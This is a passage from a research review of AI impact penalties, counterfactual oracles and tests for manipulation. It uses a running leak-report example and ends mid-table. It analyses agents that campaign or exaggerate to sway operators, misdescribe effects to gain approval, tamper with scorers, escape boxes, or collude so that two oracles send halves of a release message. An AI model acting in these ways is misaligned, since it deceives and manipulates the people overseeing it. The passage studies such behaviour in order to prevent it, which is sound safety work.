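The simplest exception covers whatever message the agent sends. Armstrong and Levinstein's usual penalty compares a forecast in which the AI starts, written X, with one in which it doesn't, written ¬X. If O is the message, the new penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

Here V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables take in a possible world w, and the bar means "given". Both forecasts now assume that people receive O. A backup system sends a random message whenever the AI fails to start, so people could receive O even without the AI. A random message will almost never give a leak's location in clear English, but the probability isn't zero, so the AI can still forecast what would follow if it did.

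People react the same way to the same words whoever wrote them, so their reactions cancel out. In the leak example, R is zero for every message, so the agent sends the campaigning message whatever the value of μ.

The agent also campaigned when the company left all human reactions out of the penalty, but the exemption for the message is narrower. If the agent cut the power to a pumping station and engineers rushed out to restart it, the penalty would cover both the power cut and the engineers' work, because neither results from the words of the message.

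Armstrong and Levinstein admit that this does nothing to make O itself safe. The penalty blocks the agent's other routes to influence and confines the risk to the message, which they say can still be very dangerous.

A designer can reduce that risk by limiting what the agent may send. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a low-bandwidth one must either choose from a list of answers that people consider safe or keep its messages too short to manipulate anyone. If the water company accepted only a map reference, the agent could not send a campaign for sensors or an exaggerated warning.

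Even a short answer can bring about what it predicts, as when an oracle names a stock and investors rush to buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. Asking where a leak is meets this condition, but asking whether the company will replace its whole network within ten years does not, because a "yes" might persuade it to start. They also recommend scoring each answer separately, because an agent that collects points over a year, like the water company's, could send a series of map references that each look harmless but together get much of the city dug up.

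### Conditioning on a later success

Armstrong and Levinstein's next exception depends on how things turn out. It replaces the message O in the formula with A, a later announcement that the advice was good:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|

In their example, people want to know which of a thousand stocks will do best, and the AI recommends one. A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others. If the AI never starts, a random selector picks the stock instead, so the probability of A is 1 in 1,000.

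Suppose the AI picks the winner 60% of the time. An ordinary penalty could include the rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 60%. Under the new formula, both forecasts assume that the chosen stock won, so the rise doesn't count. Anything else that distinguishes the AI's success from a lucky guess still counts. For example, the penalty would still apply if the AI made its stock win by ruining the other 999 companies, because the world would then look very different from one in which somebody had picked well by chance.

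Armstrong and Levinstein call this AI a "probability pump" because it makes a possible but unlikely outcome much more likely. It can give only advice that the random selector could also have given, but it gives the best of that advice.

They condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. They warn against making the announcement the AI's goal, since the AI could then arrange a false one. In a world without the AI, nobody has that incentive, so the announcement is a reasonable sign of success.

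An announcement of success stops being a fair sign of success when success by luck is too improbable. Suppose people announce a success by mistake once in a million cases. With a thousand stocks to choose from, about 99.9% of the announcements made without the AI would still be correct. If the random selector had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, as it might with a formula for a new drug, about 99.9% of the announcements would be mistakes. The AI would then have to make the world resemble one in which people wrongly believed they had a cure. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask that success without the AI not be too unlikely.

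For the water company, the backup could pick one of a thousand stretches of pipe, and A could be the crew's report that it found the leak there. The repair then happens in both forecasts, so the plain message gets no penalty and keeps its full point. The campaigning message still adds 90 units of change beyond the repair, so it scores −12 points when μ is 0.15.

But the discouraging message also gets a full point. It makes the crew's report unlikely, but the penalty covers only the cases in which the crew ignores the warning and finds the leak. Nothing limits what the agent may cause when the crew doesn't report. For the stock adviser, the penalty leaves out the 40% of cases in which its advice turns out to be wrong.

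### Splitting the answer between two agents

Some useful changes are too large to happen by luck. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the planet would change almost everything afterwards. They therefore use two AIs. Alice earns points for the correct x-coordinate and Bob for the correct y-coordinate.

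Each AI's score and penalty depend only on what happens if the other is off, even though it may be almost certain that the other is on. If Bob is off, the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so Alice changes very little by giving the correct x-coordinate. The same is true for Bob with the coordinates exchanged. Both AIs therefore give the right answer, and the laser hits the asteroid when both are on, which is about 98% of the time if each has a 1% chance of being off.

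The exemption covers only what the two answers achieve together. If Alice escaped from its box or hid something dangerous in its coordinate, the harm would occur even if Bob were off, so the penalty would include it.

This works well in the leak example. One agent could give the leak's north-south position and another its east-west position. One coordinate only narrows the leak down to a line across the whole city, and nobody would dig up the whole line. Each agent therefore expects no repair, so it isn't penalized for the digging and gains nothing by discouraging it. An argument for sensors would persuade the company even without the other coordinate, so the agent that made it would receive the full penalty.

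The method can also handle yes-or-no questions, which have no coordinates to divide. A machine tosses a coin and shows the result only to the agent. The agent sends the true answer after heads and the opposite after tails. Its message is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" whatever the truth is, so people learn nothing from it until the machine reveals the toss. If the penalty covers only the case in which the toss stays secret, the agent can answer with almost no penalty. The method therefore doesn't need a second AI, as long as the agent disregards the case in which people can use its answer.

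An agent will find it hard to disregard that case when it can see it happening. Armstrong and Levinstein consider two robots that walk around and notice each other. Each has to act as if the other were off while watching it move, so it must invent complicated explanations for what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein call the resulting behaviour undefined and don't expect the robots to aim the laser properly.

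They considered having each AI write a helper that could operate in the open. The AI would work out general rules for low impact in a world where the other AI is off, such as not filling the universe with self-replicating probes, and the helper would follow these rules everywhere. The helper might conclude that low impact forbids giving the right coordinate, but designers could prevent this by conditioning on a successful deflection, as with the stocks.

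A harder problem is that many rules give the same result when the other AI is off but different results when it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. The penalty covers only the case where the other AI is off, and there the rule has a low impact. People find this rule artificial, but philosophers have long struggled to say in general what separates natural categories from artificial ones, and Armstrong and Levinstein had no solution.

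Two answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits to express, but the people asking trust no message longer than 5 bits. These people could ask two low-bandwidth oracles for half of the answer each. But if nobody can check one half without the other, both oracles could gain by sending halves of a message that gets them released. Alice and Bob have no such incentive, because neither gets any reward in a world where the other's half exists.

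Yudkowsky's article on low impact describes a related failure, which he credits to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and each will do all of it if the other stops. Each calculates that the same things would happen without it, so each counts its own impact as almost zero, even though together they change a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein would prevent this by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch, and note that designers stop patching when they run out of objections, which may be before the design is safe.

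### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle also answers as if nobody could use what it says, but it has no impact penalty. Instead, the designer rewards the oracle only when nobody has read its answer.

After the oracle answers a question, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

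R′ = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle expects the highest score when it reports its true expectation. One such rule subtracts the squared error, (F − o)². The oracle's best answer is then E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody sees the answer.

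The oracle has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as alternating between two modes. The system can influence the world when people read its answer, but it has an incentive to do so only when the answer determines its reward, and in that mode it lacks the ability.

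In the leak example, the oracle would give the correct location, since the leak is in the same place whether or not anyone reads the answer. It would gain nothing by campaigning for sensors, provided that the company scored each question separately, but it wouldn't lose anything either. The design removes the reasons for sending a harmful message but doesn't penalize sending one.

After an erasure, the company would also need a surveyor to find the leak without the answer, so that the automatic system could score the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure hides the answer.

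They illustrated the difference between the two situations with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, a company's profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction, because investors and customers react. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits from the erased cases only. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not in the cases where people could see the forecast.

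For example, a company would make 6 without a forecast. The oracle correctly predicts that it will make 6 if nobody reads the answer. If people read it, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle scored on what happens after publication would therefore have a reason to announce 10.5.

The lower forecast is sometimes more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. A water company that asks how much a pipe will leak next month wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, so that it can prevent the leak. An investor who wants to know what shares will be worth after everyone has read the forecast needs one that accounts for readers' reactions.

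### Hidden answers that leak out

Hiding an answer works only if people can't get it another way. After an erasure, the company would be tempted to ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle might foresee it and predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that users would follow this rule. People who want an answer will ask again, perhaps in different words, and get the hidden information anyway.

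Different organisations can cause the same problem without breaking the rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that its own answer will stay hidden but people will see the other's.

Using the figures from the profit experiment, if one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, since people will act on the first forecast. The first should then forecast 8.88, and so on until both reach 10.5. Each oracle correctly predicts a world without its own answer, but together they arrive at the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

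A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raised the same concern and suggested that the oracles' owners could coordinate their random erasures. Hiding all the answers at once would restore the forecast of 6, but rival companies would have to go without answers at the same time.

Rubi and Johannes also considered an oracle that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would want to build an oracle, so the prediction might depend on what that oracle would tell them. Predicting a world where nobody can build an oracle avoids this problem. But that world may be too unlike the real one for the predictions to be useful, and nobody can use it to check the oracle's answers during training.

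The post in which the commenter raised the concern about several oracles says that Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "safe and useful" is wrong or misleading. It restates the counterfactual oracle as ordinary supervised learning on randomly chosen cases, where a simple program compares each answer with a result the oracle couldn't affect. The post lists several remaining dangers. An oracle might predict that a hostile group will take over its scoring system and give answers that suit that group. Training might also produce a system that gives accurate answers during training but has some other goal.

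Alexander Turner objected in the comments that the scoring system is itself a physical device. He argued that if safety depends on making the device hard to tamper with, the designer is still running a system that looks for ways to cause harm. Another commenter replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, wouldn't reward tampering, so the question was what kind of system training tends to produce, which the reward formula can't settle.

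### Successors to the counterfactual oracle

Later designs use the counterfactual question without hiding any answers from users. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes a similar approach for its proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Users could ask how likely an event is if the answer is deleted immediately. The paper notes that if this condition contradicts everything in the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer might look valid. It suggests using a second copy of the system to assess whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

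*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a design with separate parts for predicting and deciding. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people read its predictions. It may still forecast those effects, treating each published answer as an outside intervention in the world. A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer, using criteria that people can inspect.

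The scaffold brings back something close to an impact penalty. It uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm is if people receive the answer than if the system gives none, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. Giving no answer serves as the null action, and people's reactions count. But only named harms count, so the scaffold would allow the plain message even though it leads to a repair. The drawback is that the designers have to name those harms in advance.

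Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training never rewards, but they haven't measured either. The result also covers only a single predictor and leaves open what happens when several interact, the situation in which Rubi and Johannes found counterfactual oracles to be weak.

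Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question. Someone who has read an answer knows that nobody deleted it, so an answer that assumes otherwise describes a situation the reader is not in. Heitzig thinks people consult an oracle because they want to be influenced by what they learn. He worries that several different answers may each come true once published, which lets the oracle choose among them. His example is a startup whose chance of success would be 10% if the oracle announced 10% and 90% if it announced 90%.

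His solution is to report a range built by a fixed rule. The rule starts with what would happen if no answer were given, adds what would happen if people acted on any part of the range so far, and repeats this until nothing new is added. If reactions are reasonably steady, the range runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-fulfilling forecast reached from there. For the company in the profit experiment, the range would be 6 to 10.5, which includes both the counterfactual answer and the self-fulfilling one.

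The starting point can greatly affect which outcomes fall within the rule's range. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, the chance of success with no answer is 40%, and the range from his basic rule includes the bad outcome of 10% but not the good one of 90%. A wider version of the rule includes both. Both versions limit the oracle's freedom to choose how it influences people, but neither limits the size of that influence.

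When several forecasts would come true, Bengio and colleagues let the Scientist AI's scaffold choose among them by criteria fixed in advance, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. The user then gets a single number, but whoever writes the criteria has to judge which outcomes are harmful.

### Exempting whatever follows from the task

A more direct rule would exempt every consequence of completing the task. In the pink-car example from Yudkowsky's article on low impact, the AI would no longer be penalized for the owners' surprise or have a reason to prevent it. But Yudkowsky thought the rule allowed too much. The AI might use paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are pink and consume everything nearby. The rule would exempt this damage too, because it also follows from completing the task.

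The obvious difference is that people accept the owners' surprise but don't want the spreading paint. But to use this difference, the designer has to tell the AI which consequences people accept, and a general penalty was meant to make that unnecessary.

Yudkowsky looked for a difference that doesn't depend on human values. Nearly every way of painting cars pink leads people to notice the colour, but very few use paint that spreads. The rule could therefore exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. In the leak example, this would exempt the repair, since most ways of telling the company the leak's location result in a repair and few result in sensors under every street.

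He then gave a case where the typical result is the wrong standard. If an AI has to shut down a nuclear power plant, people want it to take particular care to prevent any release of radioactivity, not to aim for the amount that an average shutdown would release. The size of a consequence doesn't determine whether people would accept it either. Curing cancer would reduce hospitals' income and increase the world's population, and people would accept both of these large changes.

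Yudkowsky didn't prove that every such rule must depend on human values, and he left open the possibility of a simpler distinction. But his examples make it unlikely that a designer could find one just by looking at how common or large an effect is.

As a fallback, he suggested using the measure to decide which effects to ask people about. The AI would list the predicted effects of its plan in order of size, and its operators would approve the ones they wanted. The measure would only have to capture every large effect, not distinguish good effects from bad ones.

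The water company would see the sensors listed first for the campaigning message and the repair listed first for the plain one. If it approved only the repair, the plain message would lose just 0.015 points at a μ of 0.15 and finish with 0.985. The campaigning message would still have 90.1 unapproved units of change and finish with about −12. The discouraging message could at best tie with the plain one, because preventing an approved repair no longer reduces the agent's penalty.

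For a leaking pipe, this takes only one decision, but a more ambitious plan might have thousands of large effects. In the comments on the article, someone suggested that an AI could learn to predict which changes people would object to, using size as one clue. Yudkowsky answered that checking takes time. He imagined ten people who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If the disastrous effect is 1,000th on the list of effects, they won't reach it that day.

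Asking people for approval also gives the agent a new reason to influence them. Effects they approve no longer add to its penalty, so it gains if they approve more than they should. The water company's agent, for instance, could reduce its penalty by describing sensors under every street as routine maintenance. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would somehow need to have no preference about what its operators approve.

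## Telling informed action from manipulation

A designer could judge reactions by how the agent caused them, instead of asking people to approve the consequences, and penalize only those it obtained by improper influence. The agent would then receive no penalty when the water company acts on the leak's location, but it would still be penalized for reactions to an exaggerated warning or a one-sided campaign.

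Turner's forest-fire cases range from arson to the butterfly effect. A penalty that counts all human reactions applies to every case, while Turner's general formula applies only to arson. A rule that tells informed action from manipulation needs a line somewhere in between, but the cases differ mainly in how direct and how deliberate the influence is, and neither difference separates good influence from bad. The plain message and the campaigning message both resemble persuading someone to light the fire, because in each the agent deliberately tells people something that leads them to dig.

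Turner's gunpoint example raises the same difficulty. Whether the person decides freely or under threat, the machine acts, the person responds, and a good forecaster could have predicted both. The two cases differ in whether the machine left the person a reasonable alternative, and deciding what is reasonable seems to require the kind of value judgment Turner hoped to avoid.

### Foreseeable influence and chance influence

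The butterfly effect is the easiest case to exclude. Suppose the AI that makes breakfast for the fickle voter expects the apricots to raise Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%. The penalty counts only this difference of 0.001, even if Alice then wins by a single vote. Armstrong and Levinstein add in a footnote that an AI's limitations help here, because the two probabilities stay close when an outcome is hard to predict. This helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

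If the AI could predict the voter well enough to choose apricots for their effect on the election, the difference would be large and the penalty would rightly count it. But the company's repair is also highly predictable. Counting only foreseeable reactions therefore excludes accidents but doesn't distinguish an informed decision from a manipulated one.

### Comparing with a plain answer

One proposal is to compare what people do after the agent's message with a new baseline, what they would do after a plain, correct answer. In the leak example, the plain answer leads to 10 units of change. The table excludes direct change and uses a μ of 0.15.

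| Message | Score (u) | Change through people | Difference from plain answer | Total (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 10 | −1.5 |
| Vague | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | −1.15 |
| Plain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Discouraging | 1 | 1 | 9 | −0.35 |
| Campaigning | 1.5 | 100 | 90 | −12 |

The plain message now scores highest at every μ above about 0.006. The three full answers rank the same as when a surveyor would have found the leak anyway, but here the ranking doesn't depend on the company having a surveyor. The agent also loses points for staying silent, which never happens under the inaction baselines.

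The drawback is that someone must already be able to define a plain answer. The company can write a template that gives only a street and a distance, and let the agent fill in the location. But that template leaves out a true warning about a gas main. If the warning led the company to put off most of the digging, the agent would lose 1.35 points, as much as for an exaggerated warning. The company could add a line for hazards, but it would then have to specify which hazards to include and how strongly to describe them. For a question like whether to replace the whole network, no template will work, because any useful answer has to select and weigh considerations.

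The template also assumes that the agent knows the answer. If it names the wrong street, the crew digs there and doesn't fix the leak. This outcome differs from the baseline by about 20 units, so the agent scores −3 points, compared with −1.5 for silence. The agent would therefore guess whenever it was more than 37.5% sure, unless the company had also decided what a plain expression of doubt looks like.

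Researchers who measure manipulation in people need a similar baseline. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used something close to a plain answer, a neutral agent that tried only to benefit the user. Their 233 participants discussed hypothetical choices with this agent or with one of two agents that had hidden aims. In emotional scenarios, such as conflicts with other people, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral agent. The rate was 42.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim and 41.5% for the one that also had a list of psychological tactics. Without the neutral group, the 12.8% would have looked like manipulation too. But the researchers could count harmful switches only because they had decided beforehand that active coping was the best choice and that venting, withdrawal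 and self-blame were harmful.

How influential a model appears can depend on the baseline. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measured what a conversation adds to slanted information, not to a plain answer. The cards were unusually persuasive on health questions. A model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did. The same conversations would have looked more influential against a weaker baseline.

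Political questions rarely have a plain answer, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a process, the deliberative poll, as its standard. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials and access to experts, let them discuss the issues in small groups, and survey them again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier polls (65 in all), while a control group talked about travel.

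Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. But unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people's views closer together. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts don't show that people changed their minds in similar ways. A model could match the polls by manipulating people towards the views that deliberation tends to produce. The standard also relies on whoever decides whether the briefing materials are balanced.

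### Counting only some causal routes

Another proposal looks at the route by which a message affects the agent's score. In the leak example, two of the routes are:

message → what the engineers know about the leak → repair → score

message → what the company wants for its network → sensors → score

The company is happy for the agent to use the first route but not the second. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for allowing some routes and not others. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs may be. In a causal diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control anything on a path of arrows from its action to its score. The method removes the paths that run through the delicate part.

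To do this, the designer chooses a default action, written ā. When the agent considers an action a, it calculates its score as

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the state the delicate part would have been in after the default action. The action can still raise the score by other routes, but changing Z gains the agent nothing.

Suppose the default is silence and Z is what the company wants for its network. The company doesn't want sensors after silence, so the calculation leaves them out. The campaigning message loses the extra half point the sensors would have earned and ties with the plain and discouraging messages at 1 point, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose it over the other two, or to avoid it.

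Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10 points. If the person's position is delicate and the calculation always places them on the path, pushing achieves nothing, so the robot takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way and has no reason to pull them out.

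The designer has to specify which parts of the world are delicate, what the default is, and how the delicate parts would develop under it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest modelling that development by simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how the delicate parts normally change, or freezing them in their present state. The method is safe only if the delicate parts are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm.

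The three versions were tested on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random, so the simulated preferences were not stable.

A designer could turn the method into a penalty by counting only the changes that pass through the delicate part. The campaigning message would then lose points for the sensors, and the plain message would lose none for the repair. The discouraging message is harder to classify, because it works through what the engineers believe about the site. A causal diagram shows what a message affects but not whether it is true, so the false warning loses no points if the engineers' beliefs are a permitted route,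 and a true warning loses as many points as a false one if those beliefs are delicate.

The penalty would also be hard to measure. Experiments alone can't determine how much of an outcome came by each route, except for effects within a single step. The company would need a simulation or further assumptions to work out how much of its decision came from new information and how much from a change in what it wanted.

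### Counting what people believe

A third proposal measures changes in people's minds instead of changes in what they do. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective doesn't explicitly specify. If the company makes learning the leak's location part of the objective, knowing the location isn't a side effect, but falsely believing that digging is dangerous would still be one.

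An agent can harm people without giving them false beliefs. It can leave them ignorant, for example by moving things without telling them. It can also give them a true belief that leads to harm. In one of the paper's examples, Bob thinks the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. His assistant correctly tells him that it is open, so he goes and catches an infection.

Klassen and his co-authors therefore give the robot a bonus when it finishes its task, instead of directly penalizing changes in belief. The bonus depends on how well the person is likely to do next, given what that person has seen. They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal before a person comes in. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't watch the robot. The table shows how many points the person lost because of each robot's actions.

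| Situation | Robot with no bonus | Robot that assumes people see everything | Robot that considers what people have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

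The third robot put everything back where the person expected it and walked around the sign instead of knocking it over. In the last case it closed the cupboard, because the person would otherwise have eaten the food without noticing it had expired. Closing it prevented harm, but did so by keeping the person from learning something true. By the same reasoning, the water company's agent might hide the leak's location if it expected the company to botch the repair.

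The method also requires an estimate of what people want. For the kitchen, the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand. Klassen and colleagues point out that their formula has no direct penalty for false beliefs, so a robot can deceive people without penalty as long as they do no worse. Adding a penalty for false beliefs would increase the total penalty for the discouraging message, but not for a campaign for sensors that used only true statements.

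### Counting what people want

A campaign can change what the company wants without creating any false belief, so a designer might measure preferences instead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied systems that can increase engagement by making users' tastes easier to satisfy. They choose some shifts they consider fairly safe and penalize the system for departing from them, without trying to define a bad shift.

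One safe reference is the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which is how those preferences would have changed with a recommender that chose at random. The penalty depends on how much less the user would have valued the same items under these reference preferences, so the system gets less credit for pleasing users whose tastes it has changed.

The researchers trained recommenders by reinforcement learning on simulated users and judged each one by all three sets of preferences.

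| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users of the unpenalized system got nothing of value from what it showed them, judged by their original preferences. The penalty largely corrected this, although engagement fell by about 30%. The penalized system was training to maximize the same total used in the comparison, so the rise in that total is less impressive than it looks. The method also worked when the system had to learn from users' past choices how their preferences change, which is a more useful result. The totals were then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

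The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the setting to reward manipulation. The random recommender is also a questionable model of natural change. A water company that received random messages about pipes would learn very little, so if good evidence changed its mind about sensors, that would count as a departure from natural change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless shifts, since no list of safe ones is complete.

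### What tests of manipulation measure

Penalizing manipulation requires a way to detect it in real conversations. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) defines rational persuasion as influence through reasons and evidence, and manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Most tests of language models measure either suspicious tactics in the text or changes in what people think, and the two kinds of test often give different results.

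*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured both a model's use of manipulative tactics and its effect on people's beliefs. An AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, in conversations about public policy. It found them in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when the model was given only a hidden goal, but the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds about policy. People's beliefs changed less when the model appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it maligned other groups. The researchers call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

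Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap. They measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after each person asked a model for everyday advice, then scored the conversations with methods from earlier research. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.137. That rating doesn't distinguish manipulation from good argument.

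Simulations can give a very different impression. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies in 13,000 conversations with a simulated user. Higher manipulation scores went with much lower user resistance (a correlation of −0.89). But the correlation is between averages, which hide variation among individual conversations, and GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The result may therefore reflect how GPT-4o represents manipulation more than how manipulation works on people. One advantage is that the judge also read the models' private reasoning, which gives some evidence of intention.

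People don't agree closely on what counts as manipulation either. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students judged whether dialogues contained manipulation. Their agreement was 0.429 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers over 800 helpful and harmful behaviours, many of them unrelated to manipulation. Agreement among its outside experts ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, depending on the behaviour. According to the project, the benchmark's scores don't directly measure effects on users.

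These results are a problem for any penalty. If the penalty is for manipulative tactics, the agent can stop appealing to guilt and remain just as influential, but a penalty for changing people's minds also applies when the agent persuades them with good reasons.

A more promising test is whether the influence persists after disclosure. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. People whose interface pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that aim than people without this feature. A penalty could similarly compare what the company does after a message with what it would do if it also knew that sensors would raise the agent's score.

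But every participant talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment doesn't show whether good advice would keep its influence under similar warnings, or whether people discount anything that comes with a warning. A penalty based on disclosure needs good advice to pass this test. Smith and colleagues caution that badly designed warnings can make people too sceptical.

### Whether the distinction needs a theory of values

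Some researchers think we can identify manipulation without first deciding what people ought to want. Shen and colleagues ask whether an influence is hidden, exploits a weakness or targets a particular person. They ask separately whether it is wrong, which depends on whose interests it serves and how vulnerable the person is. Farquhar and his co-authors similarly avoid ranking people's preferences by removing the incentive to change them. Hewitt and his co-authors need people to agree only on a fair way of forming opinions, not on which opinions are right.

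*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents the main opposing argument. In its example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this beforehand, but afterwards he wants to see conspiracy theories all the time. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment turns him into one, because it loses 100 points at first but gains 100 at every later step. An AI that uses only his initial preferences leaves him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.

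We can't tell from the numbers which set of preferences should count. The same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome, such as an AI offering Bob piano lessons that he disliked at first and later loved. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the AI's goal when preferences can change. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, and the cautious ones often made doing nothing the only acceptable choice. The researchers remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory.

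The example with Bob is strong evidence against a purely formal test, but it doesn't show that a designer needs a complete theory of human values. The proposals in this section need narrower judgments, such as what a plain answer includes or which of the company's beliefs are delicate. An engineer could probably make those judgments in an afternoon if the agent only reports the location of a leak. They are harder to make when the agent advises on replacing the network, because people who disagree about the right decision will also tend to disagree about which considerations a fair answer should mention.

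Even with a perfect test for manipulation, an impact penalty that exempts informed decisions would miss some of the agent's impact. If the agent gave the company accurate evidence for sensors and disclosed its own interest in them, the company's decision might be fully informed. The penalty would then exclude all 100 units of change. The plain-answer baseline would still count 90 of them, because it limits how far people's actions depart from what they would have done after a chosen answer, whatever their reasons.

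## Giving partial weight to what other people choose

A designer who can't reliably tell good influence from bad could count every reaction at a discount. If D is the change the agent causes directly and P is the change it causes through people, the penalty then uses

R = D + wP

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Counting reactions in full corresponds to a w of 1, and leaving them out corresponds to a w of 0. A value in between might give the agent only a weak reason to keep people from acting and only a weak reason to act through them.

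### One weight for every reaction

The table shows the totals in the leak example for several weights, with μ at 0.15. Silence always scores 0.

| Weight (w) | Vague | Plain | Discouraging | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 1.485 |
| 0.02 | 0.182 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 1.185 |
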